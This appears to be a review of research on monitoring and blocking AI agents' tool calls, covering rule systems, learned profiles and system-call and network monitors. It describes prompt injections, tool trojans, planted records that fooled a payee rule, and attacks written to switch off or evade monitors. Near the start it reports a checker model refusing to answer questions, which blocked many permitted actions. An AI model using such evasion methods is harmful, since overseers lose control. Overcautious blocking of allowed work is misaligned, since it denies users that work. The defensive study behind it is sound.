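Using a stronger model did not reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

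Yang and colleagues also tested whether a checker needs tool outputs, the main difference between auto mode and Auto-review. They gave nine models the same actions and procedure. Without the added sentence, the models missed 58% of forbidden actions, or 62% if they also received the tool outputs. With the sentence, they missed 9%, or 2% with the outputs. Outputs helped only when the checker had a clear rule. For example, if the agent may cancel only the user's own jobs and the command contains just a job number, the checker needs an earlier output to identify the job's owner. The researchers did not plant hostile text in the outputs, so they did not test the danger that led Anthropic to remove outputs from its checker's input.

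Even a clear rule did not always lead to a block. In one run with the added sentence, Codex's reviewer rated the user's authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 forbidden actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the added sentence, no agent proposed a forbidden action in any of the 384 runs. But the researchers took those sentences from the answer key, so the stated limits were always complete and correct. The researchers did not test partial or mistaken limits, which busy users would probably write at least sometimes.

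## Rules and learned patterns over sequences of calls

When Yang and colleagues added exact limits to each request, automatic checkers made far fewer mistakes. An ordinary program can enforce a precise enough limit without a language model, and it will decide the same call the same way every time.

A tool call can count as abnormal because it breaks a written rule or because it departs from a record of normal behaviour. An invoice assistant, for example, might have a rule that it can email only addresses on the firm's customer list. If the assistant has always looked up an address, read an invoice and sent one email, a call that exports the whole address book departs from the record, even if no rule forbids it. The two definitions can give different results for the same call, as when the assistant follows its usual steps but emails a customer's new address that isn't on the list yet.

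### AgentSpec's rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing rules. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check when it happens, and what to do if they all hold. Their example concerns an agent that a user has asked to send $100 to Bob, the user's son:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
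end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before any transfer, the system checks whether the recipient is a family member and asks the user if not. This would catch a transfer to a colleague also named Bob. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or make the model reconsider. The example is easy to read partly because the difficult part is in `is_to_family_member`, a separate function that somebody has to write and supply with the right names.

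AgentSpec intercepts the agent's loop before each action, after each result and at the end of the task. Checking its conditions took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while an average coding run took 25 seconds.

To test it, Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 25 kinds of risky code and gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 (79%). The paper's figure of over 90% seems to leave out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the risk. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. The test included no ordinary coding tasks, so it does not show how often the rules would interrupt normal work. A test with a household robot did include safe tasks. The rules stopped every hazardous task, and the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

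OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules from a few examples, and these caught 87.3% of the risky code. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the system files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned the robot from pouring any liquid, which would stop it from watering a plant. A person reading the rules could find and correct both kinds of mistake.

### Progent's changing permissions

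AgentSpec allows a call unless a rule intervenes, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every call that no rule allows. Each Progent rule names a tool and can restrict its arguments, for example by allowing Slack messages only to Alice.

Nobody could write such a list by hand for every request, so a language model writes one from the user's request before the agent has read anything from outside. The model can then propose changes as the agent learns more. An attacker's text might influence these proposals, so a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the system accepts a new policy automatically only if

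A(new) ⊆ A(old)

In other words, the new policy must not allow any call that the old one would have blocked. Any other change needs approval.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes adding three tools to the policy, a change that requires approval. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts Slack messages to that name, which doesn't require approval. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The system blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email.

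With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, though Bhagwatkar and colleagues traced most of that benchmark's high starting rate to its design. In both tests, the system automatically approved every expansion of the policy to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore show that the model wrote good policies, but not whether the approval step works. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so this review would rarely interrupt people.

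*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool's output could lead the system to loosen them. The solver can detect the loosening, but someone still has to refuse it. The solver also cannot determine whether a narrower policy is correct. Suppose the original policy lets the invoice assistant email anyone, and an attacker's message gives a false address for the customer. A new policy allowing only that address would be narrower, so it would take effect without approval.

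### Checks at the tool boundary

AgentSpec needs access to the software that runs the agent. Progent can instead run as a proxy, a separate program that the agent's calls pass through. This requires no changes to the agent's code, but the proxy misses calls to tools built into the agent.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that checks both tool calls and the tools' responses. The data's owner limits what any agent may do, and an agent's builder can only tighten those limits. The proxy can refuse a call, narrow a search or hold an action for approval. It can also remove information from a response before the model reads it. For example, it could give the invoice assistant a customer's address but remove the bank details.

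The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which uses a fuller version of this system in production. They tested a simplified version on 71 tasks in simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. A trial failed if protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took effect. Across four models, 57.6% of trials failed when the agent had data-handling rules only in its prompt, and 0.2% failed when it also had the proxy.

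The prompt mainly changed what agents told the user. It reduced the share of final answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still entered the model's context in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the prompt.

The proxy also cut the share of tasks completed from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of this loss was intended, because the proxy was supposed to refuse or hold requests in 12 of the 71 tasks. Agents completed 71.7% of the 54 tasks that the proxy was supposed to allow with some data removed or restricted. Only five tasks needed no intervention, too few to show how the proxy would affect ordinary work.

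An agent can still work out a value that has been removed. In four trials, an agent reconstructed a protected email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. Millstone and colleagues did not test rules about earlier events or running totals. They also excluded supply-chain attacks, so the results do not cover tools like postmark-mcp.

### Soteria's verified plans

A check that blocks a call can leave a task half finished. He, Desai and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *SOTERIA* by checking the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. The agent writes the plan with branches for different results. A verifier then tries to prove that every call will have valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every route through it obeys the organisation's policy.

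For example, an airline's policy might require an agent to confirm, before cancelling a booking, that the passenger has not yet flown. If the plan omits this step, the verifier rejects it and the agent tries again, up to eight times. The agent may still stray from a verified plan, or run out of attempts and start with a partly verified plan. A monitor therefore checks each call against the rules and the earlier calls. If it blocks a call, the plan shows the agent what it can do instead.

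He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks, and it broke no policy rules. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three other systems, including AgentSpec. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Benchmark | Completed by unguarded agent, with or without violations | Best alternative, completed without violations | Soteria, completed without violations |
|---|---|---|---|
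| Airline customer service | 64.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail customer service | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (files and documents) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria completed more customer service tasks than the unguarded agent, even when violations did not count against the unguarded agent, but it completed fewer tasks on Toolathlon.

The monitor blocks any call that breaks the rules used for scoring, which makes the absence of violations less surprising. In airline tests without the monitor, agents using two smaller models committed 12 and 22 violations even with verified plans. The plans were more useful for finishing tasks than for preventing violations. With GPT-5.4-mini, even an unverified plan raised the share of airline tasks completed without violations from 34% to 44%.

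A language model drafted the rules from policy documents, and the researchers checked them clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules for the three benchmarks. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so a first draft would probably have done worse. With Opus, the guarded agent cost about $0.80 per airline task, compared with $0.32 for the unguarded agent. None of the tests included an attacker.

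### Why checking one call is not enough

Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs in AgentDojo in which the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier the user has paid before, while in the attack it goes to an account number that appears only in an email. A rule that checks only the last call cannot tell the two runs apart unless it already has a list of approved payees.

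STAC is a benchmark of 483 recorded attacks, each made up of a series of calls that look harmless followed by a harmful last step. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) reports that attacks of this kind succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.1.

To catch them, a rule has to refer to earlier events. AgentSpec's conditions can do this, but a developer has to program each one. Kekatos and colleagues instead used a formal logic with built-in terms for time, and an existing program called MonPoly that checks recorded events against it. One of their rules is, in simplified form:

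for every action a: destructive(a) → approved(a) at some earlier time

They wrote five such rules, which require earlier approval for deleting things, switching off protections, making payments, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings. They assigned each tool to a category by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in its name. They then replayed recorded runs through these rules:

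| Recorded runs | Rules | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | All five | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the benchmark |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | All five | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| AgentDojo banking, GPT-4o | Approval for payments | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| AgentDojo banking, GPT-4o | Payments only to known payees | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |

The table includes only AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded. Zheng and colleagues cite the 29.3% rate correctly, but it comes from only 123 harmless runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Kekatos and colleagues consider 29.3% too high for blocking calls automatically and suggest using the rules to select runs for human review.

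AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the five rules flagged every risky type of action regardless of what came before. A simple list of forbidden words would have produced the same result. STAC has the same weakness, since the user gave permission before the harmful step in only three of its 483 attacks. In another attack, the agent called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deleted something. The rule counted that call as approval and did not flag the deletion, although the user may never have agreed.

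The known-payee rule does use the history, because it allows a payment only if the account has already appeared in the user's banking records. It flagged five fewer harmless runs than the general payment rule. Because 25 runs is a small sample, the researchers also compared the rules on 700 harmless banking runs from many models, where the known-payee rule flagged 75 fewer.

This rule works only if the record it reads is reliable. When the researchers planted text that resembled a bank record, the rule accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by making the rule accept an account number only if it came from a lookup the agent had made. The planted text then stopped working, and the rule flagged the same attacks and harmless runs as before.

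AgentDojo and STAC don't record approvals, times, the state of the data before and after each action, or whether an action can be undone, so Kekatos and colleagues could not use them to test rules that depend on these details. They propose that future benchmarks record 12 details of every event, including its time, the source of the data and the approval it relied on. They wrote their own short logs to try out timed rules, such as one that allows an export only within 24 hours of consent. MonPoly applied these rules correctly, which shows that the logic can express them but not how well they would work in practice.

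### Learning what is normal

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that learns from records of normal runs instead of relying on rules written in advance. It needs only each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls, which a company can record without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of the agents used to test TraceAegis directs patients to hospital departments. It extracts the symptoms, matches them to departments, then fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs two checklists, which the agent may fetch in either order. TraceAegis infers from past runs which tools must follow others and which can run in either order. It then splits each run into short sequences, such as the steps that lead to orthopaedics. For each kind of sequence, a language model summarises when it normally occurs, for example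 when a patient reports knee or arm pain.

TraceAegis then checks each new run in two steps. First, it flags any run containing a sequence of calls that is absent from the past runs. If all the sequences have appeared before, a language model checks whether they fit the circumstances. This second step would flag a run in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

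The other test agent submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, the researchers generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence, and the other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content. These are the best results, with those of the same language model working alone:

| Agent | Model | F1, model alone | F1, TraceAegis | Abnormal runs caught by TraceAegis |
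|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 96.3% |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.648 | 0.936 | 93.3% |

The published scores imply that about half of the runs in each test were abnormal, and that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 3% of normal hospital runs and 6% of normal purchasing runs. If only one hospital run in 1,000 were abnormal, about 97% of TraceAegis's alarms on hospital runs would be false.

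Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in five fixed stages. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 attacks that the company's testers had designed to disturb the sequence of calls. In one attack, the agent wrote its report before checking its findings. The researchers don't report how many normal runs TraceAegis flagged in this test.

All three agents follow a set procedure, which makes their normal behaviour easy to learn. A general assistant is harder to profile. If a user asks the invoice assistant to translate an invoice for the first time, the new sequence of calls will look abnormal even though the request is harmless.

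### ChainWatch's stages of attack

ChainWatch would compare a session with the typical course of an attack. Narayan and colleagues divide an attack on an agent's tools into six stages:

1. finding out which tools are available
2. behaving normally to build trust
3. injecting instructions
4. moving on to more sensitive actions
5. spreading to other servers or agents
6. sending data out

The system would describe each call with 20 numbers, including measures of the type of action, the sensitivity of its arguments and the time since the last call. A hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring something unobserved from a series of observations, would then estimate the attacker's stage at each call. The model relies on the probability of moving from each stage to every other.

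Five rules would examine the estimated stages of the last ten calls. One would block a call that sends out data the agent had read within the previous five calls, at a late stage of the suspected attack. The invoice assistant also reads a private file and then sends it, so the system could block ordinary invoices if it misjudged the stage.

ChainWatch is a design that nobody has yet run. The researchers worked through five published attacks on paper, choosing the values for each call themselves, and concluded that the system would raise its highest alert in all five. But for the attack that redirects WhatsApp messages, the only rule they list as firing gives a warning without blocking the call. They acknowledge they need records of real MCP sessions to set the probabilities and alarm thresholds. They also expect that the rule for sensitive data moving between servers could flag legitimate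 work in large companies.

### Choosing between rules and profiles

Rules suit limits that a firm can state in advance, such as who may receive a payment. Anyone can read them, see why the system blocked a call and correct a mistake. But they cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. In Zheng and colleagues' database tests, a guard that checked only whether a record had changed blocked 80% of the agent's actions when the change was harmless. A guard that checked the exact conditions for a safe action blocked none of those harmless cases and blocked every unsafe action that its conditions covered. It missed all five dangers that the researchers tried outside those conditions.

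A profile can flag an attack that nobody predicted if the attack changes the usual calls. It suits an agent that does the same job every day and has a long record of normal runs. That record must contain no attacks. TraceAegis, for example, never discards a sequence it has learned, so if it learns from a run that includes an attack, it will later treat the same sequence as familiar. The firm also needs new records whenever it adds a tool or changes the procedure. Until it has them, the profile will flag the new way of working as abnormal.

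## Watching what the tool does: system calls and network traffic

Rules and profiles that cover only tool calls miss harm that happens inside a tool. The invoice assistant might call the mail tool correctly, with the right customer and file, while the tool's code also searches the laptop for saved passwords. To catch this, a defender has to monitor the tool while it runs.

### What a tool trojan can and cannot hide

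Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldNet*, put the definition of a tool trojan into a formula. If t₀ is a harmless tool and t is a trojan that imitates it, then for every input x

output(t, x) = output(t₀, x)

The trajectory is therefore the same for both tools, so a check that reads only the trajectory has no basis for allowing one and blocking the other.

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact another computer. Its requests to the kernel are called system calls, and they show what the program is trying to do, regardless of how it is described. Network traffic shows which computers the tool contacted and when, but encryption hides the content of most traffic unless the monitor can decrypt it.

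*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a test in which a coding agent had a tool called `validate_patch` for checking whether a proposed code change was well formed. The tool made the check and returned the result, but it also tried to delete `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds passwords for groups of users. Checking a code change does not require deleting this file. The attempt appeared in the system calls, while the trajectory showed only an ordinary check and its result.

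### How AgentBouncer decides

AgentBouncer, a system for coding agents on Linux, holds a tool's system calls until it has decided whether to allow them. It covers calls that use files, start or stop programs, or connect to a network. Even a simple command makes a great many of these, so AgentBouncer tries three quick checks before it consults a language model:

1. It looks for a decision that the model has already made about the same request during this task.
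2. It consults a fixed list of 60 rules, which allow common operations such as running standard system programs.
3. It looks for an earlier permission that covers a whole folder. When the model allows a test to write one temporary file, for example, it can also allow the test to write others in the same folder.
4. If none of these applies, it sends the request to the model, which Joos and Pradel call the arbiter.

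In runs without an attack, AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per task, and only 7.8 of them needed the arbiter. The fixed rules settled almost 97%. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending every request to the arbiter would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours per task.

The arbiter receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for making it, and the operation the tool requested. It does not receive tool outputs, which could contain an injection. It judges whether the operation is necessary for the task and safe. It refuses anything unsafe, even if the task seems to need it, and allows anything clearly safe, even if the need is unclear. In other cases, the less necessary an operation seems, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe.

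The arbiter can therefore allow an operation in one task and refuse it in another. For example, an agent asked to change where the computer looks for programs may need to add a line to the file that sets up the user's command line, but the arbiter should refuse the same change if the user only asked for a documentation update.

A system call for a network connection shows only a numerical address and a port, so installing a package and sending a stolen file to a stranger can look the same. AgentBouncer therefore routes all outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests, which lets the arbiter read the full web address and the content.

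When AgentBouncer blocks an operation, the tool receives a permission error and can often continue without that operation. AgentBouncer also notes the block in the tool's output so that the agent can avoid the same problem later. In the `validate_patch` case, the password file stayed in place and the agent finished its task.

### 340 attacks on a coding agent

To test AgentBouncer, Joos and Pradel took 17 categories of attack from RedCode-Exec, an existing collection of risky code, and used five variations of each. The resulting 85 goals included deleting system files, sending data to an attacker and giving an attacker remote control. They paired each goal with a task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that show whether an agent has solved them. Each attack could reach the agent by four routes:

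- text in the task description that told the agent to run a harmful command first
- a malicious tool with a useful purpose
- a harmful script already on the machine, which the task description presented as a required check
- code in the project that did harm when the agent ran the project's tests or loaded the project

The test included 340 attacks. An attack succeeded if it had a real effect, such as a changed file or a message that reached the attacker's server. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, ran the attacker's code in over 98% of cases. The test therefore measures how well a defence works once an attack is under way, not how often agents start one.

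Joos and Pradel compared AgentBouncer with five other defences. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to each tool call. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the opening prompt in one setup and every tool call in another. Drift checks each call against a plan that a language model made from the user's request. AgentSentinel monitors system events while a tool runs. The last two columns come from 85 tasks without an attack.

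| Defence | Success rate, all attacks | Success rate, malicious tools | Tasks completed | Harmless tool calls that the defence made fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 100% | 71.47% | – |
| AgentSpec | 28.82% | 89.41% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard, opening prompt | 84.12% | 100% | 75.29% | – |
| Llama Guard, every call | 11.47% | 12.94% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| Drift | 83.53% | 100% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
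| AgentSentinel | 33.82% | 50.59% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 7.06% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

The results for malicious tools are what we would expect from the definition of a tool trojan. Drift and the prompt check stopped none of them. AgentSpec and the version of Llama Guard that checked every call stopped some, but largely by blocking ordinary work, so the agent sometimes never reached the malicious tool. With Llama Guard checking every call, the agent completed only one task in 85. Six of the 85 malicious tools succeeded against AgentBouncer.

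The prompt check blocked none of the harmless prompts, yet the agent completed more tasks with it than with no defence, so small differences in the share of completed tasks are probably due to chance. AgentBouncer's 72.94% completion rate is good evidence that it interfered little with ordinary work, but not that it helped.

AgentBouncer wrongly blocked at least one operation in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but few of those calls failed as a result. In the attack tests, most of the wrongly blocked operations involved a file of user names that commands for listing files often read. Without that file, those commands show a number instead of the owner's name.

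When Joos and Pradel removed the arbiter and refused everything that the fixed rules did not allow, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of tasks. AgentBouncer also worked when another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, served as both agent and arbiter. In that test, 7.65% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 87.06% of tasks.

### Why AgentSentinel acted too late

AgentSentinel also uses a language model to judge what a tool does to the system, but in this test it judged events after they had happened. When the malicious tool deleted the password file, AgentSentinel correctly identified the danger and killed the program responsible, but the file was already gone because deleting a file takes only one system call.

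In 24 attacks, the full harm occurred even though AgentSentinel killed the program. In another 37, it prevented only part of the harm. For example, the attacker's server sometimes received a request with some of its content missing.

Only 24 of the 115 attacks that succeeded against AgentSentinel did so because it reacted too late. AgentSentinel also could not read the web address or content of a request, and it judged the connection safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer. It did not monitor some kinds of event, and 16 of 20 attacks that stopped an unrelated program succeeded.

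Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *AgentSentinel* that their system suspends a sensitive operation, audits it, and then resumes or kills the program. However, they accept in their formal description that AgentSentinel does not undo anything the tool did before it was stopped. Both accounts could be correct if the program stops just after the operation that raised the alarm. In their own test of 60 attack scenarios, AgentSentinel's average defence success rate was 79.6%.

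### The attacks AgentBouncer missed

Thirty-six attacks succeeded against AgentBouncer, and most involved an operation that did not look harmful on its own. In some, the attacker's code read a possibly sensitive file but did nothing with the contents. The arbiter reliably refused clearly destructive operations, and 11 of the 17 categories had no successful attacks.

In one of the other six categories, the attacks tried to add malicious code to the file that sets up the user's command line. The arbiter could detect that a program was trying to write to the file but had no access to the new text, and 5 of these 20 attacks succeeded. Joos and Pradel suggest showing the arbiter that text. A stricter arbiter with the same information would also refuse legitimate changes.

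Two of the 36 attacks succeeded because an earlier permission covered too much. In one, the arbiter had allowed a harmless read and extended the permission to a large system folder, which also contained the attacker's target.

Text planted in the task description can also mislead the arbiter. Attacks succeeded 14.12% of the time on the two routes that planted text there, compared with 7.06% on the other two. The arbiter accepted doubtful operations more readily when the task seemed to call for them, because it could not distinguish the user's own words from the planted text.

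The fake Postmark server would have been difficult to detect because it made no unusual connection. AgentBouncer's proxy could have shown the arbiter the extra recipient in the decrypted request, and the arbiter could have compared it with the tool call, but nobody has tested this.

Joos and Pradel tested one agent on programming tasks and report no tests of attacks adapted to AgentBouncer. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* also warns that the kernel feature for passing system calls to another program is "explicitly not intended" for implementing security policy. A firm should therefore not rely on AgentBouncer alone. Joos and Pradel recommend using it alongside narrow permissions, input filtering and audits.

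### Argus and attacks written against it

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, another system that holds risky operations before they take effect. Argus works out from the user's own words which files and websites the task involves. It holds operations that could affect anything outside the agent's workspace, such as sending data out or deleting a file that existed before the session. If the user's request does not cover the operation, a language model decides whether to allow it. When Argus blocks an operation, it stops only the program responsible, so the agent can try another way.

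The researchers tested Argus on prompt injections, not malicious tools. They used 126 attack scenarios and four models, and on average 74.1% of attacks failed. That figure includes attacks that the agent itself ignored, so Argus was responsible for stopping a smaller share. One group of attacks was designed to switch Argus off, and all of them failed. Across the remaining groups, the published results add up to 242 successful attacks in 444 cases without Argus and 121 with it.

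Like AgentBouncer, Argus was less effective against harmful operations that resemble ordinary ones. It did well against attacks that ran unusual commands, but much worse against those that read a file or made a web request, which the task itself might also require. Its false-positive rate on 43 harmless tasks was 0% with two of the agent models but 27.9% with GLM-5.2.

Six scenarios targeted Argus's rules for allowing connections. For three of the four models, these attacks succeeded at least as often with Argus as without it. Six scenarios are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits the usual pattern of defences doing worse against attacks adapted to them.

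### Turning network traffic into a list of events

ShieldNet examines only network traffic. The paper by Yuan and colleagues first appeared in April 2026, and they revised it on 2 December.

While a tool runs, ShieldNet records every packet that the computer sends or receives. A proxy on the same computer also decrypts web traffic. ShieldNet then combines the two records into a list of events in order of time, with one line for each event. In simplified form, the start of such a list might look like this:

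```
12:01:03  name lookup    laptop -> name server   api.example.com
12:01:03  lookup answer  name server -> laptop   93.184.216.34
12:01:04  web request    laptop -> 93.184.216.34 POST /messages
```

A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the list and labels it as harmless or as one of the attack types it was trained to recognize. The model does not receive the tool's description or code. Yuan and colleagues trained it on 6,019 examples of harmless and malicious tools.

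In one test, a user asked for the current time in a city. The tool returned the correct time, but its code also copied settings from a device on the internal network. The event list included dozens of messages to that device between the request and the answer. GPT-4.1 classified this list as harmless because the user had asked for the time and received it, but ShieldNet identified the attack.

### MCPTrojanBench

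To train and test ShieldNet, Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark called MCPTrojanBench from 139 real MCP servers with 1,226 tools. They chose 29 types of attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The attacks include searching the local network for other computers, sending data to cloud storage, and receiving commands from an attacker. A coding agent inserted the attacks into the tools' code without changing their descriptions or normal outputs.

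An agent then called each tool as part of an ordinary request. To confirm that the hidden code had run, the researchers added a recognisable network signal to it. They removed the signal before recording the benchmark traffic, so ShieldNet could not use it to detect attacks. They also gave the attacks random target addresses, and harmless tools contacted some of the same addresses. The final benchmark has 24,756 malicious cases and 1,224 harmless ones.

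ShieldNet was trained on 30 servers and tested on the other 109. The table shows results for 18,945 malicious cases and 992 harmless ones. The shares of trojans caught were calculated from the paper's other scores.

| Detector | What it examines | Trojans caught | Harmless tools flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | Tool description | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.028 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Tool description | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.026 |
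| Ramparts | Tool description | 0% | 0% | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1 | Trajectory | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.2 | Trajectory | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.026 |
| Suricata | Network traffic | 3.2% | 0% | 0.062 |
| Safe-NID | Network traffic | 100% | 100% | 0.974 |
| GPT-4.1 | Network traffic | 84.6% | 34.4% | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.2 | Network traffic | 73.1% | 26.7% | 0.838 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Network traffic | 80.8% | 28.4% | 0.886 |
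| Claude Opus 5 | Network traffic | 82.5% | 26.5% | 0.897 |
| ShieldNet's model before training | Network traffic | 83.2% | 94.2% | 0.884 |
| ShieldNet | Network traffic | 99.6% | 2.2% | 0.998 |

The scanners and the models that read trajectories caught almost nothing. This was inevitable because the researchers had left everything those detectors examine unchanged. The result is a warning to anyone who relies on such a check, but it does not show that all scanning before installation is useless, because the comparison included no scanner that reads a tool's full source code. But *MalTool* (2026) found limits in detectors that analyse code, and suggests looking for differences between what a tool claims to do and what its code does.

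GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 caught over 80% of the trojans from network traffic, but they also flagged more than a quarter of harmless tools. Computers on a local network routinely send messages to find out which machine has a certain address. The general models often mistook these messages for an intruder searching the network, and this mistake alone affected 23–28% of the harmless tools. ShieldNet had learned from its training examples that such messages were normal.

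The comparison favours ShieldNet, because it had trained on traffic from the same test environment and on 26 of the 29 attack types, and the general models had no such preparation. A general model with examples of normal traffic in its prompt might do much better. ShieldNet might also do worse on an ordinary laptop, where many other programs use the network at the same time. Yuan and colleagues demonstrated it with Claude Code and malicious servers, but did not measure its false alarms in everyday work.

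ShieldNet performed well on types of server that were missing from its training. It also detected the three attack types held back from training, with F1 scores between 0.949 and 0.982, though it usually labelled them as a similar attack from its training. This is good evidence that it can recognise some new attacks, but all of them came from the same catalogue and the same method of inserting code.

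ShieldNet wrongly flagged 22 of the 992 harmless tools. Most of these exchanged data with outside services as part of their normal function, for example to post on social media. Yuan and colleagues suggest listing the services that each server should contact, but somebody would have to keep those lists up to date.

### Why a high F1 can mean little

Safe-NID, an existing network intrusion detection system, flagged every tool in the test and still had an F1 of 0.974, because about 95% of the cases were malicious.

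Yuan and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of malicious cases caught and the share of harmless cases allowed. Safe-NID scored 0.500, the same as a detector that flags nothing. ShieldNet scored 0.987 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.780. The gap between ShieldNet and Claude Opus 5 is about twice as large on this measure as on F1.

Neither measure shows how many alarms would be false where trojans are rare. At the rates in the table, if 10 of 10,000 tools were malicious, ShieldNet would probably catch all 10 but wrongly flag about 220 others. Claude Opus 5 would wrongly flag about 2,650.

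### What the network test left out

Yuan and colleagues excluded tools that run on remote servers. Hidden code in such a tool can contact an attacker without that traffic passing through the user's laptop, and AgentBouncer cannot monitor the tool's system calls either.

They also excluded harm that stays on the user's computer. The tool that deletes a password file sends nothing over the network, so ShieldNet has nothing to detect, while AgentBouncer can block the deletion. Yuan and colleagues suggest also monitoring the computer itself.

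Every trojan in the benchmark attacked each time the agent called it. Real attackers can wait, as the Deadbugz server did for three calls. A monitor that runs continuously could still catch a delayed attack when it happens, but the tests do not show whether ShieldNet would recognise an attack that sends out a little data at a time over several weeks.

The benchmark's attacks mostly create traffic that the harmless tool would not. To catch the fake Postmark server, ShieldNet would have had to detect an extra address inside an otherwise normal request. ShieldNet's near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it would catch this kind of trojan.

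ShieldNet also raises alarms but does not block anything. In live use it examines the latest 100 events at a time, and its first correct alert came an average of 5.8 seconds after the attack ended. By then, a stolen file would already have left the computer. Examining only 30 events at a time cut the delay to 0.4 seconds but raised the false-positive rate from 2.9% to 16.5%. A late alarm can still prevent the next theft if somebody removes the tool.

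### The cost in time, money and privacy

Joos and Pradel found that AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds and about a third of a cent in model fees to a coding task that took about a minute without it. AgentSentinel added 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much in fees, mainly because it called a model about 64 times per task. An extra 47 seconds matters little if a developer leaves an agent to work alone, but it would annoy someone waiting for an answer.

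ShieldNet lengthened a normal interaction by about 21%, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Opus 5 reading the same traffic. Models that read only the trajectory added about 11% but caught almost none of the trojans. ShieldNet's figure is not directly comparable with AgentBouncer's, because the agents did different work. For Argus, Kashyap and colleagues report a start-up time of about 21 milliseconds, but not how long it holds operations while it checks them.

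Decrypting traffic creates a privacy risk because the proxy can read whatever passes through it. For the invoice assistant, this may include customers' bank details, the text of emails and the tokens that give access to the mail account. Anyone who takes control of the proxy could read all of this too. But ShieldNet relies on decryption. When Yuan and colleagues switched it off, ShieldNet flagged 89.7% of harmless tools, because the agent's ordinary encrypted requests looked the same as secret transfers of data.

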